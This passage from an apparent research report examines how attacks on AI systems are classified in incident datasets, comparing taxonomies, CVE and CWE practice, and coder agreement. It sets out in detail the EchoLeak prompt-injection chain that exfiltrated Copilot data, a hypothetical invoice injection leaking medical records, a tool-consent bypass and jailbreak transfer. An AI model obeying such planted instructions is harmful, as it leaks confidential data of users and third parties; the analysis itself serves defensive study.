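- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets harmful traffic accepted as normal. An availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable.

An attacker might feed misleading traffic to a detector that keeps learning, until the detector accepts one chosen method of breaking in. That attack is causative, targeted and against integrity. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) noted in *The security of machine learning* that the axes are independent, so they yield at least eight classes.

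The 2006 scheme has no category for stealing information, although a later version added privacy violations. Specificity is also hard to code because Barreno and colleagues describe it as a continuous spectrum. Two coders may place an attack at nearly the same point on the spectrum and still label it differently, unless their codebook defines where "targeted" ends.

NIST's taxonomy first separates predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, from generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Vassilev and colleagues then classify attacks by four further questions. For generative AI, the main answers are these:

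| Question | Main answers |
|---|---|
| At what learning stage does the attack happen? | Training; deployment |
| What is the attacker's goal? | To disrupt the service (availability), make its output serve the attacker (integrity), obtain restricted information (privacy) or get round limits on use (misuse) |
| What can the attacker control or do? | Control training data, the model or outside resources that it reads; send it queries |
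| How much does the attacker know about the system? | Everything (white-box), little or nothing (black-box), something in between (grey-box) |

The NIST taxonomy has no axis called "vector". Its capability axis comes closest, because what an attacker can change usually indicates how the attack gets in. For example, someone who can edit a web page that the model reads controls an outside resource, and the attack reaches the model through that page. But an attacker who can only send queries can still attempt direct prompt injection and many extraction attacks, so a classification needs to record the technique as well as the capability.

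What the attacker knew about the model is the hardest thing to determine from an incident report. Researchers who publish an attack can state what they knew, but news reports about real attackers seldom include this information. If a coder enters "black-box" whenever nothing suggests otherwise, most entries in that column will reflect missing information.

The taxonomy's index mixes some of the categories that the four questions keep separate. It groups attacks on generative AI under five headings, of which four are goals (availability, integrity, privacy and misuse) and one, the supply chain, is a route. In *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) also criticise the overlaps, pointing out that model poisoning has three identification numbers and that "indirect prompt injection" and "misaligned outputs" describe identical attacks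 in terms of different objectives. Their guide sorts attacks into eleven types by technical method alone.

Some of the repetition in NIST's index is harmless, however. Indirect prompt injection appears under availability, integrity and privacy, but it has the same number each time. A coder can therefore record the technique by its number and the goal by its heading, and another organisation can match the records on either. Model poisoning is the problem because it has three numbers, so a program that matches records by number would treat it as three types of attack.

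Training and deployment are also not always separate. The intrusion detector that Barreno and colleagues describe may keep learning while in use, in which case an attack on the deployed system is also an attack on its training. Many current systems take in new information without any training, by retrieving relevant documents from a store when a user asks a question and adding them to the model's input. An attacker who plants a false document in that store can influence answers for months without changing the model.

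Experts classify planted-document attacks differently. Kiribuchi and colleagues put them under prompt injection, while Truong-Le and colleagues have a separate class for memory and retrieval poisoning. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes data-based attacks, which tamper with training data, from prompt-based attacks, which change what the model receives in use. A planted document would be prompt-based in this scheme, even though many people would call it poisoned data.

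Villa and colleagues also have an axis for the phase of the attack, either learning or inference (use of the trained model). They define data-based attacks as part of learning and prompt-based attacks as part of inference, so the vector a coder chooses almost always determines the phase. High agreement between coders on phase would therefore add little evidence beyond high agreement on vector.

### EchoLeak as a single record

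Researchers at the security company Aim Security found EchoLeak, a well-documented compound attack, in January 2025. They showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, send confidential information to an outsider.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses an attack that reached Copilot through an email. The attacker can email an employee but has no access to the company's Copilot. The email contains instructions for Copilot, worded like an ordinary business request. When the employee later asks Copilot about something else, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, follows the instructions, and puts confidential data into a web address in its answer. The employee's software loads that address automatically, which sends the data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

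Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June. There was no evidence that anyone had used it against a real victim, so a coder should record the harm as possible, not realised.

A single record on Hansman and Hunt's four axes might look like this:

| Axis | Label for EchoLeak |
|---|---|
| Attack vector | No good match in the original list |
| Target | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
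| Vulnerability | CVE-2025-32711 |
| Effect | Disclosure of information |

Three of the four labels are straightforward. For the vector, a coder limited to the original categories might choose "Trojan", because the email looks harmless but hides a harmful purpose. They might also choose "network attack", because the email came over a network, or "information gathering", if they go by the attack's main behaviour. The axis fails to describe this case, so coders are likely to disagree.

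Adding "indirect prompt injection" to the list would give them a category that fits. But if the list also included "email", they would again have to choose between a technique and a route. With a separate axis for each, they can record email as the route and indirect prompt injection as the technique.

### EchoLeak as linked steps

The single record leaves out how the attack got past one safeguard after another. Reddy and Gujral label the steps individually, using a list of the ten main security risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. A shortened version of their analysis gives four linked records:

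| Step | What happens | OWASP category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The email gets past a filter meant to catch prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| 2 | Copilot retrieves the email while answering the employee's question | Excessive agency |
| 3 | Copilot writes confidential data into an external web address, in a form that another filter misses | Insecure output handling |
| 4 | The employee's software loads the address through a trusted Microsoft service, which passes the data on | Insecure output handling; sensitive information disclosure |

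Reddy and Gujral also apply the category "overreliance" to the instruction for Copilot not to mention the email. EchoLeak therefore falls into at least five of the ten categories. An organisation that files each attack under only one category could justify filing EchoLeak under any of several.

Linked records preserve this detail, but even Reddy and Gujral divide the attack in more than one way. Their main analysis has four steps, each defeating a safeguard. Their diagram has five, from when the email is sent to when the data arrives. Their OWASP table separately lists retrieving the email and the instruction to conceal it, but neither is a separate step in the main analysis.

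Some of these steps are also improvements the researchers made while developing the attack. A plain link would have worked only if the employee clicked it. Content that loads automatically removed the need for a click, but the software's security rules blocked connections to unknown sites. Routing the connection through the trusted service avoided that block. In the finished attack, these are three features of one web address, not three events. One coder might record them as three steps and another as one, so their labels could not be compared row by row.

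### Parent-child records and sequences of tactics

AVOIDIT links the steps of an attack by giving each row an identification number and, where needed, the number of a parent row. The Slammer worm has a parent row for a misconfiguration and a child row for the buffer overflow. Simmons and colleagues say this helps defenders see that the worm could not have spread if the first step had failed. EchoLeak would fit the format, with the email as the parent and the later steps below it.

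However, the link between a row and its parent does not always mean the same thing. Slammer's two rows are parts of one attack. In the same table, the Windows RPC flaw is the parent of Conficker and Gimmiv.A, which were separate attacks. Someone who counted only top-level rows would correctly count Slammer once but wrongly count Conficker and Gimmiv.A as one attack. The links need labels such as "next step" and "exploits the same flaw". Each row also has only one parent, so the format cannot show a step that depends on two earlier ones.

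MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI from the US non-profit MITRE, is organised by tactics and techniques. As Kiribuchi and colleagues explain, a tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve, and a technique is the method used. ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of conventional attacks. An analyst can describe a compound attack as a sequence of tactics, with a technique for each.

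ATLAS techniques have fixed identifiers, which makes attack records from different organisations easier to pool. A program can search the records for every attack that includes prompt injection at any point, even if one organisation divided an attack into three steps and another organisation divided it into six. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, consider ATLAS suitable for integrating directly into the feeds through which organisations share information about attackers.

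The techniques overlap, however. According to the comparison by Kiribuchi and colleagues, ATLAS has separate entries for prompt injection, jailbreaks and the poisoning of document stores. One coder could record EchoLeak as "LLM Prompt Injection" followed by "LLM Data Leakage". Another might put "RAG Poisoning" before these two, because the email is among the material that Copilot looks up, a process called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search for prompt injection would return both records, but a search for poisoning would return only the second.

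A sequence of techniques also does not show how many attacks took place. An analyst who adds up the techniques in a dataset will count a six-step attack six times, so the dataset needs a separate identifier for each attack.

Bazinska and colleagues suggest a firmer rule for dividing attacks. They break a compound attack into "threat snapshots", each covering a single call to the language model. Coders who have the system's logs could count these calls instead of judging what makes a step. But the rule covers only the model's part of the attack. In EchoLeak, Copilot might read the email and write the answer in one call, and the snapshot would leave out the delivery of the email and the loading of the address.

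### One class for each attack

Truong-Le and colleagues take the opposite approach to AVOIDIT and ATLAS. Instead of labelling every step, they give each attack one class, chosen by its "decisive causal mechanism". The carrier, the target, the attacker's objective and the impact go on other axes, several of which allow more than one answer. They applied the scheme to 98 sources on attacks against agents and identified 284 distinct attacks, in eight classes:

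1. prompt injection and action hijacking;
2. attacks on tools and their interfaces;
3. poisoning of memory and retrieval;
4. attacks that spread between agents;
5. backdoors;
6. attacks on agents that operate computers or write code;
7. attacks through agent skills (reusable instruction packages) and the supply chain;
8. manipulation of goals, tasks and plans.

Coders also follow rules for deciding what counts as one attack. They split a case if the mechanism or the part of the system under attack differs materially, or if other differences, such as in the attacker's access or the means of delivery, amount to a different process. They don't split a case just because the wording or impact differs, or because an attack passes through several stages.

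In one example of the main rule, a source described a backdoor that took effect while an agent was using a tool. One coder chose the class for attacks on tools because the harmful behaviour appeared there. The other chose "backdoors". The final decision was "backdoors" because the attacker had not tampered with the tool, and using it only set off the hidden behaviour.

Before resolving such disagreements, the two coders chose the same class for 78.6 per cent of the records that both had identified, with a kappa of 0.75. That is a good result for eight classes, but it covers only 159 records. One coder identified 280 attacks and the other 251, and only 164 of their 367 different records appeared on both lists. The kappa therefore leaves out most of the disagreement about whether something was an attack, or whether it was one attack or two. Organisations that pool their records would face both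 kinds of disagreement.

The eight classes also do not fully separate mechanism from the other axes. "Supply chain" is still a route, and the sixth class is named after a kind of target. Truong-Le and colleagues handle the overlaps by setting conditions. For example, the supply-chain class applies only if the compromised component is essential to the attack, and the retrieval class only if poisoning the stored material is indispensable. Coders have some discretion in deciding what is essential or indispensable, as they do with "main" in Hansman and Hunt's rule.

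EchoLeak, which is not among their worked examples, is a useful test. The rules favour a single record, because the attack passes through several stages, from the email to Copilot and then to the attacker's server. The class should be "prompt injection and action hijacking", since Copilot treated an outsider's text as an instruction. The carrier is an email, and the objective is to obtain confidential data. This record is almost as short as the one on Hansman and Hunt's axes, and it separates the route from the technique.

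Two careful coders could still differ on at least three points, including how many attacks took place. The automatic loading of a web address through a trusted service is a conventional web weakness that does not depend on a model following instructions. One coder may count it as the last stage of the prompt injection, and another as a second attack with a different mechanism on a different part of the system.

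The class is also open to dispute. "Prompt injection" is the better choice, because the mailbox only delivered the instructions, which could also have worked if the employee had asked Copilot to summarise the email. But the attack depends on Copilot finding the email in a store of messages, so a coder could argue that poisoning the store was essential and choose the retrieval class.

Coders who agree on the class may still disagree about what activated the attack, because two of the codes, "immediate processing" and "retrieval or memory recall", could both apply. Copilot acted on the email as soon as it processed it, but it processed the email only because a later question caused Copilot to retrieve it.

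The class would be easier to assign if a codebook defined the "decisive" mechanism as the earliest one that gives the attacker control over what the system does. In EchoLeak, that is Copilot's treatment of the email as an instruction. Defining "decisive" as "necessary" would not single out one mechanism, because EchoLeak would have failed if any one of several safeguards had held. The codebook would also need a rule for how many records to create when an attack combines a manipulated model with a conventional software flaw.

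## Target: which part of the system was attacked

"Microsoft 365 Copilot" was an adequate entry on the target axis for EchoLeak. Hansman and Hunt wanted more detail where possible, down to the product's version, and this made the axis dependable for network attacks. For example, Microsoft's *A denial of service security issue about the W32.Slammer worm (813440)* lists the products at risk as SQL Server 2000 and its Desktop Engine, each in the original release or with Service Pack 1 or 2. Microsoft also stated that the worm did not target operating systems, which settled one possible dispute between coders.

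Such an entry keeps its meaning over time. SQL Server 2000 with Service Pack 2 is the same software today as in 2003, so anyone with a copy can check a claim about it. A coder can rarely record anything as stable for a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers and answers requests over the internet.

### One name for many configurations

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that a version number works as a reference because published versions of software don't change. The public name of a hosted model instead refers to a service with many parts, including the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the documents it can search, the filters that block misuse, and the hardware and software that run it. The provider can change any of these without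 changing the name.

In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, then reversed it within four days, all under the same model name. A coder who reads that someone manipulated GPT-4o that month can't tell which version was involved unless the source gives the date, and perhaps the hour.

A record that identified only the version of the weights would miss changes to the system prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports three incidents in 2025 in which users of the platform X received a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt.

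Some providers offer dated model versions, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which researchers and auditors widely treat as fixed. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether they are fixed using the "system fingerprint", a code that OpenAI returned with each answer to identify the configuration that produced it. Between March and May 2026, they repeatedly sent the same prompt to six model names, using one account and identical settings, and collected 11,600 fingerprints for each name.

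| Model name, from most to least stable | Share of answers with the most common fingerprint | Number of different fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

The results show that neither a dated model name nor a fingerprint is enough to establish that two attacks were run against the same configuration. OpenAI has not documented exactly what the fingerprint covers, and a new one may mean only that a different server answered, so we can't conclude that the August 2024 version behaved in 129 different ways.

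Two coders will both write "GPT-4o" even if the attacks they are labelling hit materially different systems, so kappa won't detect the difference. A codebook should therefore include fields for the exact model name, the date and time, and the service through which the attacker reached the model, and let coders enter "unknown" for the configuration. The service matters because other companies also host well-known models and may serve a compressed or altered copy under the original name, as Ristea and Mavroudis note.

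Outsiders can sometimes detect a change to a model. Some services return the probabilities that a model assigned to the words in its answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* presents a method that uses these probabilities to detect even a single step of further training. But monitoring has to start before the attack, and the method shows only that something changed.

Models with downloadable weights are easier to identify. A coder who has the file can record its hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents that changes if they change. The hash does not cover the system prompt, filters or tools that an operator adds, so even this entry describes only part of a deployed model.

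### Six layers of a deployed model

A coder who can't establish the version may still be able to say which part of the system the attacker went after. Six layers cover most cases:

| Layer | What it includes | Example of an attack on it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights | An altered image that the model misreads |
| Application | System prompt, filters, and the software connecting the other parts | A message that gets past a shop chatbot's rules on refunds |
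| Retrieved data and memory | Documents the system searches and notes it keeps between conversations | False prices planted in a document store |
| Tools and credentials | Browser, shell or email account, and the keys that give access to them | Theft of an agent's access key |
| Hosting infrastructure | Servers, operating systems and networks | A flood of requests that overloads the server |
| Person relying on the output | Anyone who acts on what the system produces | A manipulated answer that persuades an employee to pay a false invoice |

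Most of these layers appear in Dehghantanha's survey, which lists the components whose compromise would undermine an agent's security. The list includes the weights, the system prompt, the software that runs tools, the storage for secrets, and the stores of private documents. The survey treats writable memory as a separate point of attack and includes the machine running the agent among the assets at risk.

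The system prompt fits better in the application layer than with the weights, where Dehghantanha puts it. The prompt and the weights change separately, as the Grok cases show, and different organisations often control them. For example, a shop might write its chatbot's system prompt and rent the model from someone else.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 public records of events involving AI agents and related systems, supports including the person as a layer. One of its risk categories, taken from OWASP, covers a person who relies too much on deceptive or incorrect output and takes the consequential action. In a separate field for causal role, the registry classifies 36 records as cases in which a person acted on the output, and 31 of these involved realised harm. That high share partly reflects which events become public, but a scheme without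 this layer would have no good place for such cases.

The registry also has an attack surface field with twelve values. Some are kinds of product, such as "coding agent" and "consumer chatbot", while others are components, such as "memory store". A coding agent with a corrupted memory fits two values, and the registry lets coders enter both. Separate fields for product and component would make missing entries easier to notice.

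Other schemes are coarser. Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis of 500 attacks that places 53.6 per cent at the model level, 35.2 per cent at the data level and 11.2 per cent at the deployment level. An organisation that used six layers could probably merge its labels into these three, but splitting the three into six would require going back to the sources.

Coders are most likely to disagree about whether the target was the model or the application. When a chatbot obeys a malicious message, one coder will say that the model followed it and another that the application failed to block it. Dehghantanha advises operators to assume that a model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, which favours the second view. A practical rule would be to choose "model" if the attack also works on the model alone, and "application" if it depends on the operator's prompt, filters or connections.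 Many reports won't give enough information to apply this rule, so coders also need an option for "model or application, unclear".

### The component attacked and the party harmed

According to *Slammer Worm Dissection*, the worm significantly disrupted financial, transportation and government institutions. Hansman and Hunt's target axis records the product under attack, so these victims do not belong on it.

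Later taxonomies sometimes put the part attacked and what the attacker took in one list. In AVOIDIT, Simmons and colleagues include "application" and "user" among the possible targets. An attack on an application targets specific software, while an attack on a user retrieves the user's personal information. If an attacker breaks into an application to steal personal information, both labels fit.

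AI systems make this overlap more common because they often handle information about people who never use them. Suppose an insurance company gives its staff an assistant that can search claim files and send email. The owner of a repair shop submits an invoice containing a hidden instruction to send a certain customer's file to an outside address. When an employee asks for a summary of new invoices, the assistant retrieves the invoice, follows the instruction and emails the customer's medical details to the attacker.

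Three coders could give three defensible answers to the question "What was the target?":

| Answer | Reason for choosing it | Where a multi-axis record should put it |
|---|---|---|
| The document store | It is the only part of the system that the attacker changed | Route |
| The assistant | The attacker took control of its behaviour | Target, in the application layer |
| The customer | The attacker wanted the customer's data, and the customer suffered the leak | Harmed party |

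The coders agree on every fact and differ only about what "target" means, but a single column would make them appear to disagree about the attack. They could all enter the same information in three columns if the codebook defined the target as the component whose behaviour the attacker diverted, or whose contents or service the attacker compromised as an end in itself.

The document store would be the target if the invoice contained a false repair cost instead of an instruction. The assistant would report the figure accurately, and the attacker would have succeeded by corrupting the store's contents. Dehghantanha notes that poisoned documents and indirect prompt injection overlap when the retrieved text contains instructions. Coders could therefore check whether the planted text contains false information or instructions, and enter both targets if it contains both.

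Krawczyk and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database already has separate core fields for the implicated system, the organisation alleged to have deployed it, and the harmed or nearly harmed parties. In the example, these are the assistant, the insurer and the customer. Editors fill in the core fields for nearly every record, so a pooled dataset could probably include the harmed party from the start. The core fields don't include the layer, so coders would have to work it out from the original reports.

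Similar field names can also mislead. Kumar and colleagues give each record in their registry one causal role. When a system makes a consequential request without a human choosing it, they count that as action by the agent, so the insurance attack would probably not be among the 69 records with the role "AI as target". A researcher who searched only for "AI as target" would miss many attacks in which someone manipulated an agent into acting.

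### One attack on many models

Slammer reached many victims through one product. Attacks on AI can also transfer, meaning an input developed against one model works against others. An attacker can perfect a jailbreak on a downloaded model, where nobody is watching, and then try it on hosted ones. The attack then targets several products from different companies, which may share no software.

Hansman and Hunt's rules allow several targets in one record. Similarly, Simmons and colleagues name more than one version of Windows in a single row for Conficker. Splitting an attack into a separate record for each model makes it easier to look up everything known about one product, but changes the statistics. Suppose a collection contains 19 attacks that each work on one model and a jailbreak that works on eight. The jailbreak accounts for one of 20 records (5 per cent) if each attack gets a single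 record, but eight of 27 (about 30 per cent) if attacks are split by model.

Kumar and colleagues give each campaign or coordinated advisory one record, however many victims or copies of malware it involves. They warn that equally weighted records don't represent equal numbers of affected people. Their method suits counts of attacks, but a plain list of targets omits information about whether an attack transfers between models. A model may be missing from the list because the attack failed against it or because nobody tried.

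A better arrangement is one record for each attack, linked to a table with a row for each model tested. Each row gives the model's exact name, the test date and whether the attack succeeded. Researchers can then count either attacks or affected models. They need the failures to calculate how often an attack transfers, and the dates because a provider may have changed the model since the test.

Even this table can include the same model twice. In the fingerprint study by Ristea and Mavroudis, the general name gpt-4o returned 94 per cent of the fingerprints that also appeared under gpt-4o-2024-08-06. This fits OpenAI's documentation, in which the general name pointed to the August 2024 version. A jailbreak that succeeded under both names would look like evidence that it transfers between models, although the tester had probably attacked the same model twice. Chatbots from different companies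 can cause the same mistake if they rely on the same model.

### Exposed servers and the old hierarchy

The traditional levels of hardware, operating system, application and network still work well for classifying attacks on the computers that run a model. Many people run downloaded models with Ollama, a program that has no login by default, and some leave it open to the internet. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports 290,887 interactions with four decoy Ollama servers over 84 days. About 79 per cent were requests for information, such as the software version or the list of available models.

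Some visitors attempted conventional attacks. They entered file paths where the server expected a model name, hoping to obtain passwords and keys, or tried to install cryptocurrency-mining software. A coder can classify these targets by working down from software to server applications to Ollama. Genuine Ollama servers return their version on request, so the entry can often be as precise as the one for SQL Server.

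The label "Ollama" is too broad for other attempts in the same data. Visitors sent 27 requests to insert text related to a Bitcoin demand into a model's instructions, and others asked the model to print earlier messages. These attempts targeted the application layer, while the mining software targeted the host machine. The record therefore needs to name both the product and the layer. The decoys had no model behind them, so the study can't show which attempts would have worked.

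The decoys also attracted attempts to disguise models. Elzer and colleagues recorded 29 attempts to create a custom model under the name of an official one, and 172 system prompts telling a model to pretend to be a different, highly capable one. An investigator should therefore not rely on the name in a server's list or the model's own answer to identify a model.

The other old levels remain useful within the infrastructure layer. "Operating system" fits an attack that takes over the host machine, "network" fits a flood of traffic that cuts off a model's servers, and "hardware" fits damage to a robot's camera. "Hardware" does not fit an altered stop sign, because the camera records the sign accurately and the model misreads it.

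## Vulnerability: what was exploited

Someone classifying a network attack can usually look up the CVE number of the flaw it exploited, as with the Slammer worm, instead of judging the flaw themselves. This also works for attacks on AI that exploit a flaw in ordinary software, but it works much less well for attacks that exploit something a model learned in training.

### Looking up the flaw and its type

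CVE lists individual flaws in particular products. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reported that it held about 327,000 records in April 2026. Organisations known as numbering authorities, many of them software suppliers, assign the CVE numbers. A second catalogue, Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), lists types of weakness, such as "stack-based buffer overflow". The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) require each CVE record to name at least one affected product and the type of vulnerability, preferably as a CWE entry.

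For example, the *Common Weakness Enumeration* from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, includes a record for a prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a platform where programmers store and review code. The record gives the type as CWE-1427 and lists three ranges of affected versions, one of which starts at 17.8 and ends before 17.8.2. Two coders who had read different news stories about the flaw could both find this record and would then enter the same product, versions and type.

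Coders agree because the numbering authority has already made the difficult decisions that there was a flaw, that it was a single flaw, and which type it belonged to. If the authority chose the wrong type, every coder who looks it up will copy the mistake, and kappa will still be high.

Looking up a flaw also gives less detail than it used to. NIST adds information such as severity scores and product lists to CVE records in its National Vulnerability Database. *NIST's New Prioritization Criteria for CVEs, Examined by Experts* (Alger, 2026) reports that since April 2026 NIST has done this immediately only for records that meet its priority criteria. For other flaws, a coder can still copy the CVE number but may have to work out some details from the supplier's advisory.

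### How the CVE programme treats AI

The 2024 CVE rules forbid numbering authorities to accept or reject a case solely because of the type of technology, and they list AI as an example. A flaw qualifies if an attacker can exploit it to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a product or its data.

Applying that test to AI has been difficult even for specialists. In January 2025, the programme's working group on AI surveyed its members about which cases should get a CVE number, and the CVE Program (2025) described the results as "surprisingly mixed". By October the group had drafted a playbook for suppliers of AI products. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the group emphasised that most problems arise in the applications that use models, not in the models. Earlier that year, the CVE Board noted that the group also planned to review a proposal for AI tags on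 CVE records, which would help researchers find relevant records without guessing which words the descriptions use.

### CWE's entries for AI

As of version 4.20, released in April 2026, MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* lists four CWE entries that apply only to AI.

| Entry | Weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | Inadequate detection or handling of altered inputs | A car's model misreads a slightly altered stop sign |
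| CWE-1426 | Improper validation of generative AI output | Software loads a web address that a model wrote, without checking it |
| CWE-1427 | Improper neutralisation of input used in prompts | Software adds an email to a prompt in a form that the model can take as an instruction |
| CWE-1434 | Insecure setting of a model's parameters in use | An operator makes a model's answers so random that they become unreliable |

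Most of these entries describe something the software around the model fails to do, so a coder can look for a missing check even if nobody can point to a fault inside the model.

CIRCL's *CWE 1427* shows that the entry for CWE-1427 lists "prompt injection" only as an alternative, "attack-oriented" term. This distinction is useful for a multi-axis scheme because prompt injection is what the attacker does and belongs on the technique axis, while the failure to neutralise the input belongs on the vulnerability axis. Entering "prompt injection" on both axes records the same fact twice. MITRE acknowledges that it is still difficult to tell common attacks on AI from the weaknesses behind them.

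EchoLeak, the attack in which an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data, fits two of the four entries. Copilot's software put an outsider's email into the prompt (CWE-1427) and then let a web address in the answer load automatically (CWE-1426). A CVE record can list both, but a coder limited to one could justify either. According to CIRCL, the guidance for CWE-1427 also warns that indirect prompt injection and jailbreaks may have a different root cause. The coder would have to decide whether the mistake was failing to neutralise the email or trusting it at all.

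A flaw can be hard to classify by type even when it has a CVE number and a fix. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, from another public vulnerability database, includes CVE-2026-78379, a flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools. One of these tools runs Python code and normally asks a person for consent first. A crafted prompt could make an agent call it through a second tool, which passed on a setting that turned off the consent request. The flaw is recorded as improper neutralisation of input used in prompts, but a coder could reasonably call it a failure of access control, because the second tool should not have passed on that setting no matter who asked for it. MITRE notes that many reported AI vulnerabilities are weaknesses common to most kinds of software.

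CWE's hierarchy can resolve some of these differences. CWE-1427 is a child of CWE-77, the entry for command injection, so a program can group records labelled CWE-1427 under CWE-77. Merging CWE-1427 with an access-control entry would lose most of the information.

### Why EchoLeak has a number and a jailbreak does not

EchoLeak has a CVE number, CVE-2025-32711. A message that makes ChatGPT explain how to build a weapon would not get one from OpenAI, although OpenAI is a numbering authority for its own products. OpenAI's November 2025 policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems of model behaviour or content, and directs reports of them to separate safety channels (OpenAI, 2025).

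The technique doesn't explain the difference, because both attacks use text to override a model's instructions. Microsoft (2023) had already added "command injection" to its list of vulnerability types, defining it as the ability to inject instructions that make a model deviate from its intended behaviour. Read literally, this definition also covers many jailbreaks.

The consequences of the attacks are more informative. EchoLeak could send a company's confidential data to an outsider, which is clearly a loss of confidentiality. The jailbreak gives a user text that OpenAI wanted to withhold, but it doesn't expose anyone's data or interrupt the service.

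A coder could still argue that the jailbreak qualifies, because the CVE definition also mentions conditions that allow someone to violate a security policy. *Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Krsul, 1998) similarly defined a vulnerability in terms of the policy that determines what is allowed in a system. The question is therefore whether a ban on weapon instructions is a security policy. OpenAI treats the ban as a matter of safety instead, and the rules give numbering authorities considerable discretion over such questions.

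Whether a flaw in a hosted service gets a CVE number also depends on the supplier's policy. OpenAI generally doesn't reserve numbers for problems on its own servers. The flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, also a hosted service, leaked data, but OpenAI would probably not have numbered an identical flaw in ChatGPT. The CVE rules allow records for such flaws and have a tag for products that exist only as hosted services. If a supplier declines to number a publicly disclosed flaw, the 2024 rules require a higher body in the programme to decide whether it is a vulnerability and, if so, to have another authority number it.

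Whether these cases received CVE numbers therefore depended on whether the attack had a recognised security impact and on what the supplier was willing to number. A researcher who compared the CVE counts of Microsoft and OpenAI would partly be comparing their policies. A blank in the vulnerability column can mean that the supplier excludes this kind of case, that nobody asked for a number, or that the coder didn't find it. A codebook should have a separate value for each of these reasons.

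The rules for assigning CVE numbers also change. EchoLeak's email had to get past a filter meant to catch prompt injection, but that bypass alone might not have qualified for a number. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 2026, advise against counting the ability to bypass an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability. Exceptions include techniques that are fundamentally ineffective and implementations with a specific flaw. The 2024 version's example of an exception was a product that explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern but fails to. A filter that failed to block a particular jailbreak it was advertised as blocking might therefore have qualified in 2025 but not now. The programme doesn't apply new rules to old records, so the catalogue may contain similar cases with different outcomes.

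### A catalogue with room for jailbreaks

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) covers problems that CVE leaves out. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) explains that AVID's taxonomy has three dimensions of risk (security, ethics and performance) and also includes the stages of machine-learning development. The taxonomy can cover a model that produces biased or unreliable answers even if no attacker is involved.

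Golpayegani and colleagues consider AVID's published data format an advantage over the taxonomies of other incident collections because it makes records easier to exchange and extend. But coders using the same format can still choose different labels. One coder might file the weapon jailbreak under security because a user defeated a safeguard, and another might file it under ethics because the output could help someone cause harm. AVID can describe more AI cases than CVE, but it needs rules for choosing a dimension when a case fits two.

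### Weaknesses that appear only sometimes

A flaw in ordinary code usually remains until someone changes the code, and an investigator can often trigger it at will. But language models commonly generate text partly at random, so the same jailbreak may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

Suppose an attack succeeds on 10 per cent of attempts, each independent of the others. A coder who tries it ten times has about a 35 per cent chance (0.9 to the power of 10) of never seeing it work. If two coders each try it ten times, there is about a 45 per cent chance that only one of them will see it succeed. They will then disagree about whether the weakness exists, although neither has made a mistake. With 50 attempts each, the chance of this disagreement drops to about 1 per cent. The coders need to record how many attempts they made and how many succeeded, and the codebook needs a threshold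 for counting a weakness as present, because better definitions would not prevent this disagreement.

Weaknesses are also hard to count. The 2024 CVE rules call for separate numbers when flaws are "independently fixable", so that a supplier can repair one without repairing the other. For flaws in code, an engineer can check whether one change removes both. But suppose a developer trains a model to resist 50 wordings of a jailbreak, and two still work. The 50 wordings might reflect one weakness that the training only partly removed, or several separate ones. The rules recommend a single number when the authority assigning it is unsure, which at least gives coders a default.

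The weakness may also return after a fix. The Strands record lists version 0.8.5 as fixing the flaw, so a coder can treat later versions as repaired unless a new report appears. A developer who trains a model to refuse a jailbreak has less assurance, because later training for another purpose can weaken the refusal. The jailbreak may then work again, although there was never a faulty line of code to put back. The 2024 rules allow a numbering authority to give a new number to a weakness left by an incomplete fix or to keep using the old one. Two authorities could therefore both follow the rules, yet one could record a recurring jailbreak as one vulnerability and the other as two.

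### Design, implementation or configuration

When a flaw has no CVE number, Hansman and Hunt's coders fall back on Howard's three classes. The insurance assistant that obeyed a hidden instruction in an invoice and emailed out a customer's medical details is a good test, because all three classes seem to fit:

| Class | Reason for choosing it |
|---|---|
| Design | The model receives the insurer's instructions and the invoice as one text, so even a faultless implementation has the weakness |
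| Implementation | The programmers should have filtered the invoice or marked it as untrusted before adding it to the prompt |
| Configuration | The insurer let an assistant that reads strangers' documents send email to any address |

As with the phished password, coders have to judge who was at fault, and more facts about the attack won't necessarily settle that.

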